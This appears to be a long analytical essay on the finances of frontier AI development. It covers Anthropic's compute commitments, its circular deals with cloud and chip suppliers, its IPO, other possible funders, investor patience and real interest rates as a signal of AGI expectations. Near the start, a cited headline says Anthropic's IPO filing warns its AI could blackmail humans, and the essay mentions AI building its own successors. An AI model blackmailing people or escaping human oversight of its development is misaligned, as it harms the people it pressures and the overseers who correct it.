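A developer could respond by improving its programming tools while leaving other abilities alone. This goal is narrower than AGI, but much of the work of building AI is programming, so better programming tools would also help the company do AI research, whether or not it is aiming at anything radical.

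### What developers say they are aiming for

OpenAI's stated target, repeated in its September 2026 post *Research acceleration*, is an automated AI researcher by March 2028. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* describes a future stage called "closing the loop", in which AI agents could become capable enough to build and train their successors, a process also known as recursive self-improvement. It dates this stage only as "20XX?". In the month Anthropic published this, Fortune (2026) reported that the company favoured a pause in AI development, but only if several well-funded frontier labs in different countries stopped under the same conditions.

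Anthropic said in its IPO prospectus that near-future models could substantially automate AI development, according to IBTimes UK's *Anthropic IPO Filing Warns Its AI Could Blackmail Humans*. An amended version in November added that the company might imminently reach the point its safety policy defines as dramatically accelerated progress due to AI (Infobae's *Claude ya escribe el 90% del código de Anthropic* (2026) quotes the passage in Spanish). Anthropic based this on its expectations of future models, not current ones. It also said it didn't expect to be able to safely let Claude build successive frontier models with full autonomy and no meaningful human oversight, even if this became technically possible.

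Mowshowitz calls recursive self-improvement the core of Anthropic's business plan and says the company expects to lose without it. The second claim is a paraphrase, and it is much stronger than the prospectus's warning that Anthropic's safety measures "could slow our capability gains relative to competitors" that don't adopt similar limits.

Such statements may partly serve to raise money. *Anthropic IPO filing to put AI investment boom to the test* quotes the prospectus as predicting that AI will transform every sector of the economy more than industrialisation or electricity did, which would appeal to buyers of the shares. The warnings serve a legal purpose, since a company can face lawsuits for leaving a serious risk out of its prospectus and so has reason to mention even unlikely ones. A public target like OpenAI's may help with recruitment as well as fundraising, and missing it would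 do little harm beyond embarrassment.

Signed contracts are better evidence, because they cost the company money if it is wrong. The Tech Portal's *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since* (2026) reports that Anthropic has committed to about $895 billion of purchases and leases, nearly all for compute and infrastructure. Anthropic can end some of these commitments early. It agreed to pay SpaceX about $3.1 billion a month to use chips into 2029, but it can leave from early 2027 with 90 days' notice. Yeni Şafak counts at least $417 billion that Anthropic must pay regardless of business conditions.

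These contracts show that Anthropic expects to need far more compute, but it could use that compute to serve ordinary customers. The share of compute that goes to research would be better evidence of its aims. Its headcount is also ambiguous. Mowshowitz puts it at about 5,300, with more than $6.6 million of yearly revenue per employee. A company that expected AI to do most of its research might well stay this small, but so might one that relied on others to sell its products. Almost half of Anthropic's revenue in the first half of 2026 came through the cloud businesses of Amazon, Google and Microsoft.

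The contracts do make it harder to stop at today's products. About $70 billion of the commitments falls due within 12 months, while Anthropic's annualized revenue in the third quarter of 2026 was about $68 billion. If sales stayed at that level, the company would have to cover staff and other costs from its cash, which stood at about $132 billion before the share sale added more than $100 billion. It could do this for a few years, but only by spending money that investors had provided for growth.

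## How cloud companies pay for frontier research, and who else could

In 2023 Anthropic had revenue of $41 million, according to Mint's *Anthropic’s IPO prospectus by the head-spinning numbers*. That year Amazon and Google agreed to invest a combined $6 billion in the company. Muppidi and Huang report in *Future in motion* that Anthropic then spent much of this money on the two investors' cloud services. Deals like this let a developer train models long before revenue from customers can cover the expense, but they tie it to suppliers that sell competing models.

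### Money that comes back

Suppose a cloud company buys $4 billion of a developer's shares, and the developer promises to spend that money on the company's cloud. If supplying the computing costs the cloud company 60 cents for each dollar it charges, the shares cost it $2.4 billion, which is also the most it can lose if the developer fails. But if capacity is scarce and another customer would have paid $4 billion for the same chips, the cloud company gives up the full $4 billion to get the shares.

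The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces US competition law, obtained internal documents about three such partnerships: Microsoft's with OpenAI, and Amazon's and Google's with Anthropic. The FTC staff report *Partnerships Between Cloud Service Providers and AI Developers* (2025) describes the pattern as circular spending. One cloud company listed the developer's cloud spending first among its reasons for the deal. One also noted that it risked little, because it could rent the equipment to somebody else or use it itself if the developer ran out of money. At least one of the companies has said publicly that its investment and its cloud contract are separate, but the staff found documents suggesting that several of them may see the two as linked.

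The cloud companies also gained knowledge. At least one could use the outputs of its partner's models to train its own, and one called its partnership a "multi-year crystal ball" for predicting what equipment AI would need. In return, the developers got discounted computing and help from the cloud companies' engineers. Microsoft built a supercomputer for OpenAI's exclusive use. The documents end in September 2024, and the deals have grown much larger since then.

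### Amazon and Anthropic

By the end of 2024, Amazon had invested $8 billion in Anthropic. Alongside the first $4 billion, Anthropic promised to spend at least that much on Amazon's cloud, so Amazon could get the full amount back as cloud revenue.

The current terms are much larger. According to Mint's *Explained*, Amazon has now invested $13 billion in Anthropic, can invest another $20 billion, and has agreed to provide up to $15 billion in financing. Anthropic must spend at least $110 billion with Amazon by April 2036. If it uses less computing than that, it pays the difference, and it can cancel only if Amazon seriously breaches the contract.

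Amazon releases $5 billion in financing each time Anthropic meets a target for computing capacity, and Anthropic can use the money to pay its computing bills. Whatever it pays Amazon becomes cloud revenue, and Amazon also gains if its Anthropic shares rise in value. But all the money Amazon has offered since 2023 adds up to $48 billion, or 44% of Anthropic's minimum payment. Customers or other investors have to supply the remaining $62 billion. Amazon can't own more than 12% of Anthropic, and it has no votes or board seat.

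Microsoft's partnership with OpenAI developed similarly. Microsoft had invested $13.75 billion by late 2024 and was OpenAI's exclusive cloud provider. After OpenAI restructured in October 2025, Microsoft's stake was worth about $135 billion, according to tportal's *Novi moćan AI savez*. OpenAI agreed to buy another $250 billion of Microsoft's cloud services, and Microsoft gave up its right of first refusal to supply OpenAI's computing.

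### Chip makers that finance their customers

Chip makers make similar deals. In November 2025 Nvidia announced it would invest up to $10 billion in Anthropic, and Microsoft up to $5 billion. Anthropic promised to buy $30 billion of computing from Microsoft and to take a gigawatt of capacity based on Nvidia's chips. AMD has agreed to buy up to $5 billion of Anthropic's shares and to supply capacity that should cost more than $20 billion, according to CNA's *Anthropic's $518 billion AI buildout*. In its October 2025 deal with OpenAI, AMD instead offered its own shares to the customer. OpenAI can buy up to 160 million of them for a cent each as it buys AMD's chips, which works like a discount.

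A supplier can also guarantee its customer's debts. UA.News' *Anthropic discloses $895.4B in data center commitments* describes a $63 billion deal in which banks and the investment firm Blackstone finance a new company that buys chips and networking equipment from Broadcom and leases them to Anthropic. If Anthropic stops paying and the equipment sells for less than 72.5% of the outstanding debt, Broadcom pays the difference. For example, if Anthropic defaulted with $40 billion outstanding and the equipment sold for $20 billion, Broadcom would pay $9 billion to bring the lenders' total to $29 billion, and the lenders would lose the remaining $11 billion.

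The resale price could be low, because the leased equipment includes Google's specialised chips, which fewer companies can use than Nvidia's. A default by Anthropic would probably also come when demand for AI had fallen and other developers were trying to get rid of equipment too. Stijn Van Nieuwerburgh, a finance professor at Columbia, points out that such guarantees make individual loans safer but may concentrate risk in the wider financial system.

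Broadcom has also agreed to finance some of Anthropic's lease payments by buying up to $42 billion of notes that can convert into shares. The notes normally pay 9% interest, but they cost Anthropic more if it misses certain revenue conditions. The rate then rises to 13%, and Broadcom may convert the notes at 85% of the shares' market price. On $10 billion of notes, yearly interest would rise from $0.9 billion to $1.3 billion, and conversion would give Broadcom shares worth about $11.8 billion.

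### When circular payments hide weak demand

Suppose a chip maker invests $10 billion in a developer, which spends it all on the chip maker's chips. The chip maker reports $10 billion of sales regardless of how much the developer goes on to earn. If customers pay the developer $15 billion for what the chips produce, the investment has only let the developer make a sensible purchase sooner. If they pay $2 billion, the chip maker has in effect exchanged its chips for shares in a struggling company, but its sales won't reflect this until the developer stops buying.

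Something like this happened to makers of telephone equipment around 2000. Lucent lent money to new telephone companies so they could buy its products, and the loans supported its sales until borrowers such as Winstar went bankrupt.

One can tell the cases apart by comparing what outsiders pay the developer with what its suppliers put in. In 2023 Anthropic had $41 million of revenue, while its two cloud suppliers had promised it $6 billion. By the first half of 2026, it was earning nearly twice what it spent on compute. Mowshowitz points out that Anthropic had raised $141.1 billion by the end of June and still held $131.7 billion. It had therefore used less than $10 billion of its investors' money in its entire history, enough for about six months of computing at its 2026 rate, so circular payments can't explain most of its recent spending.

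The demand may still be less independent than it looks. Muppidi and Hirsch report in *7 figures to figure out Anthropic’s business* that five customers provided about a quarter of Anthropic's revenue in the first nine months of 2026, and that many customers can leave at any time. Some buyers are probably start-ups that spend investors' money, and they would cut back if investors lost interest in AI.

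Suppliers' profits are an even weaker guide to demand. *Anthropic, Adding It Up* (capefearadvisors) cites a quarter in which Amazon reported a $12.3 billion gain, mainly on its Anthropic shares. Those shares rose in value because investors thought Anthropic was worth more, which doesn't mean that customers had bought more of its products.

### Adding up Anthropic's commitments

News reports have given very different totals for what Anthropic has promised to spend. Most of the differences come from what each total includes.

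| Total | Source of the figures | What it counts |
|---|---|---|
| About $450 billion | Draft prospectus | Cloud contracts, without leases of Broadcom equipment |
| $518 billion | Draft prospectus | Six partners, including Broadcom |
| $542–567 billion | October filing | $417 billion of agreements, plus capacity reserved for 2028–2031 |
| $807 billion | Press tallies of the October filing | Commitments and possible spending |
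| $895.4 billion | Filing of 2 November | Anthropic's own total of purchase commitments and leases |
| $900.9 billion | Filing of 10 November | The same total, updated |

The $518 billion is the sum of $111.1 billion for Google, $110 billion for Amazon, $31.4 billion for Microsoft, $161.2 billion for Broadcom equipment, $84.5 billion for SpaceX's AI unit and $20 billion for AMD. Removing Broadcom and adding $86 billion for the smaller cloud companies Nscale and Lambda gives about $443 billion. That is close to the $450 billion in Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic’s New Prospectus Shows Revenue Is Growing Fast*, which relays a Wall Street Journal report, so the two figures probably cover much the same contracts.

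Anthropic later raised its commitments to Google, Microsoft and SpaceX by a total of about $60 billion. With those increases, its contracts with named suppliers come to about $664 billion. Anthropic also expects to receive $125–150 billion of Google chips between 2028 and 2031. Adding the chips gives $789–814 billion, so the $807 billion tallies probably included them. IBTimes UK's *Anthropic's IPO Filing Reveals AI Computing Commitments Through 2045* warns against treating the $807 billion as a fixed debt, because it combines contracts with different terms.

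Anthropic's own total of $895.4 billion leaves out those Google chips, so it must include over $200 billion of other commitments. Some of these are probably for data centres that Anthropic has begun to lease more directly. Infobae's *Anthropic se comprometió a gastar USD 895.000 millones en centros de datos* (2026) reports that $213.8 billion of the total is subject to termination rights or to conditions such as financing and official permits. That leaves about $682 billion of firmer commitments. The last payments are due in 2045.

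### Whether Anthropic can pay

The latest total includes $70.7 billion due by September 2027, according to Observer's *Dario Amodei Undeterred by Claude’s Growing Costs as Anthropic Begins IPO Journey* (2026). That amount is slightly more than a year of Anthropic's revenue at the third-quarter rate, but the company has ample cash to cover it.

Annual payments are larger after the first year. Of the $895.4 billion, $447.5 billion is due before the end of 2030. About $378 billion of that is due in the three and a quarter years after the first year, an average of $116 billion a year.

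If Anthropic's revenue stayed at $68 billion a year and its costs other than compute stayed at about 45% of revenue, as in the third quarter, those costs would be $31 billion a year. Anthropic would then be short by about $33 billion in the first year and $79 billion in each year after that. Observer reports that Anthropic expected to raise $84.6 billion after fees by selling shares at the middle of its proposed price range. Together with the $132 billion it held in September, this money would last until about the start of 2030. It could last longer if Anthropic dropped conditional contracts. Ending the SpaceX contract alone would save roughly $37 billion a year.

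If its other costs stayed the same, Anthropic could cover all of these commitments with revenue of $147 billion, a little more than twice its current rate. It projects revenue of about $190–200 billion for 2028, according to CNA's *Anthropic to rent AI computing power from Nscale for $45 billion*. The commitments would then take about 60% of revenue, close to the 58% it spent on compute in the third quarter. The contracts look affordable if sales roughly triple, but they would be dangerous if growth stopped.

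Booking too little capacity is also expensive. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has called the range of possible demand a "cone of uncertainty". In the third quarter, customers wanted more than Anthropic could supply, so it bought $5 billion of computing on short contracts, which cost much more than long ones. This probably contributed to its $567 million operating loss, after a $974 million profit in the previous quarter.

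A standard formula shows how much capacity a company should book. Let a be the profit it loses for each dollar of capacity it lacks, and b what it wastes on each dollar it doesn't need. It should keep booking until the chance of having enough reaches

a / (a + b).

In the first half of 2026, each dollar of compute that Anthropic used to serve customers brought in $6.84 of revenue. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* estimates that the company kept 66% of its revenue after marketing, partners' fees and the costs of serving customers. Each dollar of compute it lacked would therefore have cost it about $4.50. If unneeded compute is worthless, the formula gives 4.5/5.5, or 82%, so a company in this position should expect to have spare capacity about four times in five. If it could always buy the compute it lacked at twice the usual price, a shortage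 would cost it only $1 for each dollar of compute, and the result would fall to 50%.

### Larger training runs and idle chips

Developers can use spare capacity for research, so it isn't completely wasted. Tom's Hardware estimates that Anthropic spent at least $5.93 billion, about two-thirds of its compute bill, on training, research and internal use in the first half of 2026. Serving paying customers took 27%. Muppidi and Huang report that Anthropic expects to have more than 3.5 gigawatts of computing capacity this year and aims to double that next year. Unless customers take almost all of the increase, Anthropic will have room for much larger training runs.

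When sales are weak, Anthropic must still pay for the chips in contracts it can't cancel, so using any that would otherwise sit idle for a training run adds almost nothing to its costs. A bad year for sales could therefore speed up its research for a while, contrary to the stall argument. This would last only as long as the company could pay its bills. If it ran severely short of cash, it would have to cut salaries and cancel every contract it could, and its research might slow abruptly.

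The danger also gives a developer a reason to keep releasing better models, because it needs the sales to pay for capacity it has already ordered. A developer that rents by the month could shrink if sales were weak, but one that owes $116 billion a year has to grow. This pressure may lead developers to favour products that sell quickly over research that takes ten years.

### Suppliers that are also rivals

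Anthropic says in its prospectus that the incentives of Amazon, Google and Microsoft "may not be fully aligned" with its own. The three companies have been unwilling to supply all the capacity Anthropic wants, according to Asianet Newsable.

A cloud company can gain or lose when the AI developer it partners with wins a customer. Suppose the customer pays the developer $100 million a year, and the developer spends $50 million of that on the cloud company's computing. The cloud company makes $20 million of profit on the computing and perhaps $2 million through its shares in the developer. If the customer came from another company, the cloud company gains $22 million. If the customer had been using the cloud company's own AI model, at a profit of $50 million, the cloud company loses $28 million overall. This is the replacement effect again, except that here the established firm supplies the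 newcomer.

According to the FTC's documents, executives at one cloud company agreed that it made no sense to "double-spend" on generative AI when they had already invested in a developer. That partnership may have reduced the number of companies attempting frontier research. Another company, by contrast, treated its partnership as a "bridge" until its own model was competitive. The documents also describe a contract that effectively stopped a developer from releasing a new model on its own service before it was available on its partner's cloud.

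SpaceX is another supplier with its own models. Its prospectus, quoted by Willison (2026), described a May contract under which Anthropic would pay SpaceX $1.25 billion a month and either company could leave on 90 days' notice. The notice period protected Anthropic from paying for chips it didn't need, but it also meant that a rival could cut off its supply within three months. The long contracts with Amazon and Google give Anthropic a more secure supply but less freedom to leave.

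Anthropic is trying to depend less on the cloud companies. It runs its models on four makes of chip and, under a plan called Anthropic Direct, will lease computing capacity in data centres that outside partners build and operate, according to UA.News' *Anthropic commits up to $567 billion for computing capacity*. Anthropic also says that money from its share sale could let it choose its equipment and lenders more freely. If its growth continues, customers and ordinary investors could gradually replace the cloud companies as its main source of money, although it would still need other companies' data centres.

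### What governments could pay for

A government could afford frontier AI. The US federal government spends roughly $200 billion a year on all research and development, nearly three times what Anthropic owes in the coming year. The Apollo programme cost about $25 billion between 1960 and 1973, or more than $250 billion in today's money. Congress paid for it because of rivalry with the Soviet Union, but spending began to fall even before the first moon landing.

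Governments have also paid for research with no prospect of early profit. CERN, the European particle physics laboratory, has received public money since the 1950s, and Canadian public funding helped keep research on neural networks going when few companies were interested. Such support weakens the stall argument's fourth premise, because a government doesn't need a return within an investor's lifetime, or at all.

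Existing public programmes for AI are far too small to fund frontier research. In 2022 more than a thousand researchers trained BLOOM, an open-weight language model, on a French public supercomputer with a grant of computing time worth about €3 million. In 2023 a US task force proposed spending $2.6 billion over six years on computing and data for academic AI research. At $70.7 billion a year, the rate of Anthropic's commitments, that sum would last about two weeks. A government could spend far more in an emergency, but it would probably do so to beat another country, which would give it its own reasons to hurry.

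### Donors and prizes

OpenAI began as a non-profit whose founders announced $1 billion of pledges in 2015, but it received only about $130 million in donations. In 2019 it created a company that could take investors' money, and Microsoft invested $1 billion that year. Even the largest foundations would struggle to fund frontier research today. The Gates Foundation plans to spend about $9 billion in 2026, which would cover less than seven weeks of Anthropic's commitments. Philanthropy has done more for cheaper work that markets neglect, such as treatments for diseases of the poor and much early research on AI safety.

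AI companies could themselves create much larger charities. Anthropic has issued about 847 million shares to a subsidiary it set up for public benefit. The shares are worth $63 billion at the $74 a share assumed in Anthropic's prospectus, but they would be worth least if frontier AI stopped being profitable.

Prizes have worked when the goal was clear and entrants could finance themselves. The US defence research agency DARPA offered $1 million in 2004 for a driverless car that could cross a stretch of desert. No car got far, but five finished a similar course the next year, when the prize was $2 million. Teams competing for the $10 million Ansari X Prize for private spaceflight, which was won in 2004, spent over $100 million in total. They did so partly for publicity and the hope of later business.

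Prizes are much harder to use at the frontier of AI. If four equally good teams each had to spend $10 billion, each would have a one-in-four chance of winning, so the prize would have to be $40 billion for them to break even on average. Each team would also have to raise its $10 billion before anyone won. Most would turn to investors or cloud companies, so a prize would add to corporate funding without replacing it.

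### Small donors and volunteers' computers

Many small donors can together fund major research. The March of Dimes, an American charity founded in 1938, collected tens of millions of dollars a year at its height and paid for Jonas Salk's work on a polio vaccine. Its donors expected no financial return, but they feared a disease that might paralyse their own children. Few people have such a personal reason to help pay for training a larger language model. If each donor gave $50 a year, it would take 1.4 billion donors to match Anthropic's $70.7 billion.

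Volunteers can also lend computers. In 2020 Folding@home, a project that simulates how proteins move, briefly had more computing power than the world's fastest supercomputers because so many people joined during the pandemic. Its work splits into pieces that each computer can finish separately, whereas computers training the same AI model have to keep exchanging updates to it.

Suppose volunteers train a model with 10 billion parameters, and each computer sends two bytes per parameter after every step. Sending these 20 gigabytes takes over two hours on a home connection that uploads 20 megabits a second. If the computers exchange updates only once every 500 steps, the average delay falls to 16 seconds a step. But training such a model in the usual way needs about 160 gigabytes of memory, and a good gaming card has 24, so several computers would have to split each copy of the model and exchange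 data much more often.

In 2024 Prime Intellect trained a 10-billion-parameter model, INTELLECT-1, across three continents by having the machines share updates infrequently. Contributors provided up to 112 data-centre chips, not home computers. If a million volunteers each lent a graphics card for eight hours a day, and each card were a tenth as fast as a data-centre chip, together they would match about 33,000 such chips running full time. Anthropic's 3.5 gigawatts could run 1.75 million chips, assuming each chip and its supporting equipment use two kilowatts.

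Universities and charities could do more for research into new methods, because such research can be cheap. In 2017 Google's researchers trained the largest model in their original transformer paper in three and a half days on eight chips. Either could pay for an experiment of that size today, but would need a much richer partner to find out whether the method still worked at the scale of a frontier model.

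## Whether investors will wait for the returns

Charities and volunteers can't pay for frontier AI, so most of the money has to come from investors who want it back. The fourth premise of the stall argument is that they want it back before radical research can return it. There is good evidence of this problem in medicine and corporate science. Investors have been more patient with AI companies so far, probably because those companies' sales are already growing fast.

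### Cancer drugs that take a long time to test

The premise is hard to test, because nobody can observe the projects that companies would have started with more patient investors. Budish, Roin and Williams (2015), in *Do Firms Underinvest in Long-Term Research?*, got around this by studying cancer drugs. The FDA usually wants evidence that a cancer drug helps patients live longer, which takes many years to collect if the patients would live a long time without the drug. For example, a private company paid for a 3-year trial in men whose prostate cancer had spread, while the US National Cancer Institute paid for an 18-year trial in men with early prostate cancer.

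Budish and his co-authors matched trials from 1973 to 2011 with survival rates for 201 groups of patients, defined by the type of cancer and usually by how far it had spread. About 10% of patients with metastatic cancer, which has spread to distant organs, survive for five years, compared with about 70% of those with localised cancer. Nearly 12,000 trials enrolled patients with metastatic cancer, and about 6,000 enrolled patients with localised cancer. Only 523 trials aimed to prevent cancer. An earlier draft, *Do fixed patent terms distort innovation?* (2013), reports that a ten-percentage-point increase in five-year survival was associated with 8.7% fewer trials.

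Researchers might have fewer promising ideas for treating early cancers. To check this, Budish and colleagues looked at leukaemias and lymphomas, where the FDA often accepts blood-cell counts as evidence that a drug works, so trials don't have to run until patients die. Among these cancers, groups with better survival did not have fewer trials. In the draft, they also found that blood cancers had 112% more trials than other cancers with the same survival rate. The American Economic Association's *Are there "missing" cancer drugs?* (2015) adds that survival improved for both the mild and the deadly blood cancers between 1973 and 2003, while most of the improvement in other cancers was in the deadly ones.

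The number of trials fell more steeply with survival time when companies paid than when public bodies did, which suggests that society's benefit from getting a drug sooner doesn't fully explain companies' preference for short trials. All six approved drugs for preventing cancer relied either on substitute measures, such as blood counts, or on publicly funded trials. Budish and his co-authors estimate that the delays cost Americans diagnosed with cancer in 2003 about 890,000 years of life, worth $89 billion at $100,000 a year. In The ASCO Post's *Study Finds Underinvestment in Long-Term Cancer Research*, Williams says the companies aren't doing anything wrong, given the incentives they face.

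*Research Priorities and Resource Allocation in the Investigation of New Drugs* disputes the pattern, reporting that drug companies mainly sponsor trials for breast, lung, prostate and colorectal cancer, and that patients with three of these often survive for a long time. But these cancers are very common, so they offer large markets. Budish and his co-authors accounted for the number of patients, and in their draft they found a similar pattern when they compared stages of the same cancer.

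A more serious limitation is that the study can't separate the effect of investors' impatience from the effect of patents. A US patent lasts 20 years, and drug companies usually apply for it before their trials begin. Suppose a drug earns $100 million a year until its patent expires, and investors discount future profit at 10% a year. If the trials take 3 years, the drug is worth $605 million on the day the company applies for the patent. If they take 18 years, it is worth only $30 million. If the law instead protected both drugs for 17 years after launch, the slower one would be worth $135 million, or $466 million if investors also discounted at 5%.

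Patents matter much less to AI developers than to drug companies, so only the cost of waiting applies to AI, and it seems smaller there. Developers can test a model within weeks of training it and start selling it within months, so their investors are more like the sponsors of a leukaemia trial than of a prevention trial. The cancer evidence gives more reason to worry about AI research that would show no sign of success for ten years.

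### Companies that gave up basic science

Big American companies used to do more of this kind of research. AT&T's Bell Labs invented the transistor in 1947, and chemical companies such as DuPont ran large laboratories for basic science. According to a 2020 paper by Ashish Arora, Sharon Belenzon and colleagues, research fell from about 30% of American companies' spending on research and development in 1985 to less than 20% in 2015. The rest went to development, which turns existing knowledge into products.

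Investors seem to have approved of companies doing less science. In 2018, Arora, Belenzon and Andrea Patacconi reported that publishing by company scientists declined between 1980 and 2006, and that the stock market came to value companies' scientific research less but continued to value their patents. New inventions still depended on science, and companies still wanted its results, but they were increasingly content for universities to produce them.

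Impatience could explain the retreat from science, but the companies may also have struggled to keep the benefits of their research. In a 2021 paper with Lia Sheer, Arora and Belenzon found that companies did more research when their own inventions used it and less when their rivals' inventions did. Even a perfectly patient investor would refuse to fund research if competitors were going to collect most of the reward. Where companies retreated for this reason, the retreat supports the stall argument's second premise rather than its fourth.

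Managers can also be less patient than shareholders would like. In a survey of 401 finance executives that John Graham, Campbell Harvey and Shiva Rajgopal published in 2005, about 80% said they would cut spending such as research, advertising and maintenance to meet an earnings target. *A double-edged sword*, a study of institutional investment in entrepreneurial firms, cites other research that attributes this impatience to pressure from stock analysts and from institutions that trade shares frequently.

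AI companies have spent heavily on research while other companies have pulled back. But much of the money pays for larger or better versions of methods that already work. Investors could fund this work generously and still neglect alternatives, and that neglect would matter a great deal if the current methods stopped improving.

### Spending more cash than comes in

Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta invested $207 billion in the third quarter of 2026, up from $113 billion a year earlier, according to Finance.ua. Only Microsoft had any free cash flow, which is the cash left from a company's operations after capital expenditure.

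| Company | Capital expenditure, third quarter | Free cash flow, third quarter |
|---|---|---|
| Amazon | $75.8 billion | −$33.5 billion |
| Alphabet | $51.4 billion | −$9.1 billion |
| Microsoft | $45.2 billion | $18.6 billion |
| Meta | $34.9 billion | −$2.1 billion |

A year earlier, Amazon, Alphabet and Meta had a combined free cash flow of $36.4 billion. Meta has now had its first quarter of negative free cash flow since it listed its shares in 2012. The companies are still profitable because accountants spread the cost of a data centre over its useful life when calculating profit, but deduct it from free cash flow immediately. Amazon made a net profit of $20.7 billion in the same quarter, according to IBTimes UK's *Amazon Just Reported $42B in Negative Free Cash Flow* (2026). Its free cash flow had also been negative before, at −$23.5 billion in the year to June 2022.

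The companies are also raising money from outside. Alphabet planned to sell $85 billion of securities, and Meta announced plans to sell $95 billion with support from Nvidia, AMD and Broadcom. By the end of September, Alphabet had committed to $924 billion of future purchases, according to Fitzgerald.

They have not planned cuts in response. CNA's *Amazon sinks as AI spending eclipses fastest cloud growth in five years* (2026) reports that Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, expects to spend "meaningfully more" in 2027 than the $220 billion planned for 2026. Alphabet's finance chief expects a significant increase, and the Taiwanese news site UDN's *微軟資本支出低於預期* (2026) puts the year's spending at over $300 billion. Quiroz-Gutierrez's *Wall Street wipes $1 trillion from the stock market* (2026) reports that several banks expect AI-related capital expenditure to reach $1 trillion in 2027.

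Shareholders were less enthusiastic, and the four companies lost almost $900 billion of market value after publishing their results. Alphabet's shares had their worst day ever. On 30 October the companies in the Nasdaq 100, an index dominated by technology, lost more than $1 trillion. In a similar fall in July, seven large technology companies had lost $787 billion in one day (Revell, 2026, *Magnificent 7 stocks shed hundreds of billions amid AI spending fears*).

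Worry about spending was only one cause of these falls. Intel had given a poor forecast in October, Amazon expected a weak holiday season, Google's search revenue was growing more slowly, and in July investors were also worried about a war with Iran. The companies kept their plans for 2027 even though their shares had fallen, which is the opposite of what most finance executives in the 2005 survey said they would do. Founders hold a majority of the votes at Alphabet and Meta, so other shareholders can't force a change there, but Amazon's founder has no such majority.

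Suppose the four companies spend $740 billion on data centres in 2026, with 65% going on servers that last six years and the rest on buildings that last 20. (Alphabet reports about this split and a six-year life for its servers.) To earn 10% a year on that money, they would need roughly $141 billion of extra cash each year after running costs. If better chips made the servers worthless after three years, the companies would need about $224 billion. Amazon's cloud business, AWS, made an operating profit of $17.8 billion in the third quarter, or about $71 billion a year. Its revenue grew 39% and that of Microsoft's cloud service, Azure, grew 48%, so $141 billion is plausible, but only if growth continues.

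### A share sale in a falling market

Anthropic's shares began trading publicly on 19 November 2026, when the Nasdaq composite fell 2.3% and the S&P 500 fell for the sixth session in a row. The company raised $81 billion, the most ever in a first share sale, according to a Wall Street Journal report carried by Hindustan Times. Nvidia, Google, AMD and other companies bought another $26 billion of shares privately. The public shares were sold at $83 each, opened more than 30% higher, and closed up 17%. The investment company BlackRock asked for about $10 billion of shares and received half. Individual investors could buy up to 20% of the offering, according to Revell (2026), in *Anthropic begins trading on Nasdaq in record-breaking IPO*.

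At the closing price, Anthropic was worth about $1.8 trillion, counting all the shares it may have to issue. It had made an operating loss in its latest quarter. If buyers want a 10% annual return and the company pays no dividends, it would have to be worth about $4.7 trillion in ten years. If its shares then traded at 25 times its profit, it would need to earn about $187 billion a year. People who pay this price are at least willing to bet on profits many years away.

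Investors may not be planning to wait for those profits. Shareholders can sell at any time, so even an impatient investor can buy into a slow project and rely on finding another buyer later. This helps young companies raise money, but it makes funding depend on what investors expect each other to think. If Anthropic's shares fall, it keeps the $81 billion, but the next company that wants to sell shares would have a harder time. The $26 billion is weaker evidence of patience than the rest, because Nvidia, Google and AMD want Anthropic to keep buying chips and computing capacity.

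Going public could make Anthropic itself less patient. In a 2015 paper, Shai Bernstein compared technology companies that listed their shares with similar ones that planned to but withdrew, often because the stock market had fallen. After listing, the quality of the companies' own inventions declined, measured by how often later patents cited them, and many of their best inventors left, though the companies also bought more inventions from others. Anthropic's founders hold just over half of the votes, which should protect its research from some of this pressure, but they can't stop employees from leaving once their shares make them rich.

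### What customers get for their money

The best argument for waiting is that developers' sales have grown extremely fast. Axios' *Anthropic faces AI spending backlash before IPO* put Anthropic's revenue at nearly $50 billion a year in June 2026, and by the third quarter it had reached an annual rate of about $68 billion. Customers are paying for a product that already exists, so an investor can expect a return without believing in AGI.

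It is less clear that customers are making money from what they buy. In a survey of nearly 1,000 companies by the consultancy Bain, cited by Axios, 40% said AI had cut their costs by less than 10%. Whether a saving of that size is worthwhile depends on the price of the AI. A company that saves 5% on costs of $1 billion gains $50 million, which leaves it $40 million ahead if it paid $10 million for the AI and $10 million behind if it paid $60 million. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, called concern about costs "the most fair criticism of AI so far".

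Ivan Yotzov, Nicholas Bloom and colleagues published a larger survey in February 2026, covering almost 6,000 executives in the US, the UK, Germany and Australia. About 70% of their companies used AI, but over 80% reported that it had not affected employment or productivity in the previous three years. The executives who used AI averaged about an hour and a half a week. They expected AI to raise productivity by 1.4% over the next three years.

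Companies often pay for new technology before they know how to use it, so developers can earn a lot from them for a while. That revenue will last only if the benefits arrive or the companies are willing to keep waiting for them. Some of the spending is a mistake. A consultant told Axios that one client had accidentally spent half a billion dollars on Claude in a month. The story may be exaggerated, because that client would have provided about an eighth of Anthropic's revenue at the time.

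Sales can also grow quickly while most companies see little benefit, because a small number of heavy users, most obviously those writing software, account for much of the spending. These customers may be getting excellent value, but eventually few will be left to sign up. An AI developer that needs to roughly triple its sales, as Anthropic does to pay for its contracts, probably also has to persuade the companies that now use AI for an hour or two a week to use it far more.

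### Interest rates as a test of expectations

In 2023 Trevor Chow, Basil Halperin and J. Zachary Mazlish proposed using real interest rates (interest rates after inflation) to test whether investors expect AGI soon. People who expect AGI to make them much richer within ten years have less reason to save now and may want to borrow, and people who expect it to kill them by then have little reason to save either. In both cases, borrowers would have to offer higher interest to persuade anyone to lend, so real rates should be high if investors think AGI is near.

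A standard formula for the real interest rate is

r = ρ + γg + δ,

where ρ is how much people prefer the present to the future, γ is the curvature of utility from Jones's model, g is the growth of consumption, and δ is the yearly risk of extinction. Suppose ρ is 0.5%, γ is 1, growth is 1.5%, and there is no risk of extinction. The real interest rate is 2%. With growth of 10% it would be 10.5%. A 1% yearly risk of extinction would add one percentage point in either case.

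Chow, Halperin and Mazlish also compared countries' growth forecasts with the yields on their inflation-linked bonds, and found that higher expected growth went with higher real rates. They concluded in 2023 that long-term rates were too low for investors to be expecting AGI soon. An investor who did expect it soon could borrow cheaply for 30 years and spend the money before AGI arrived.

The test is much better at ruling out near-certainty than at ruling out a substantial chance. Suppose AGI would raise growth to 10% from ten years from now. By the same formula, the real interest rate on a 30-year bond would depend on how likely investors think this is:

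| Chance of AGI in ten years | Real interest rate on a 30-year bond |
|---|---|
| 0% | 2.0% |
| 20% | 2.6% |
| 50% | 3.8% |
| 100% | 7.7% |

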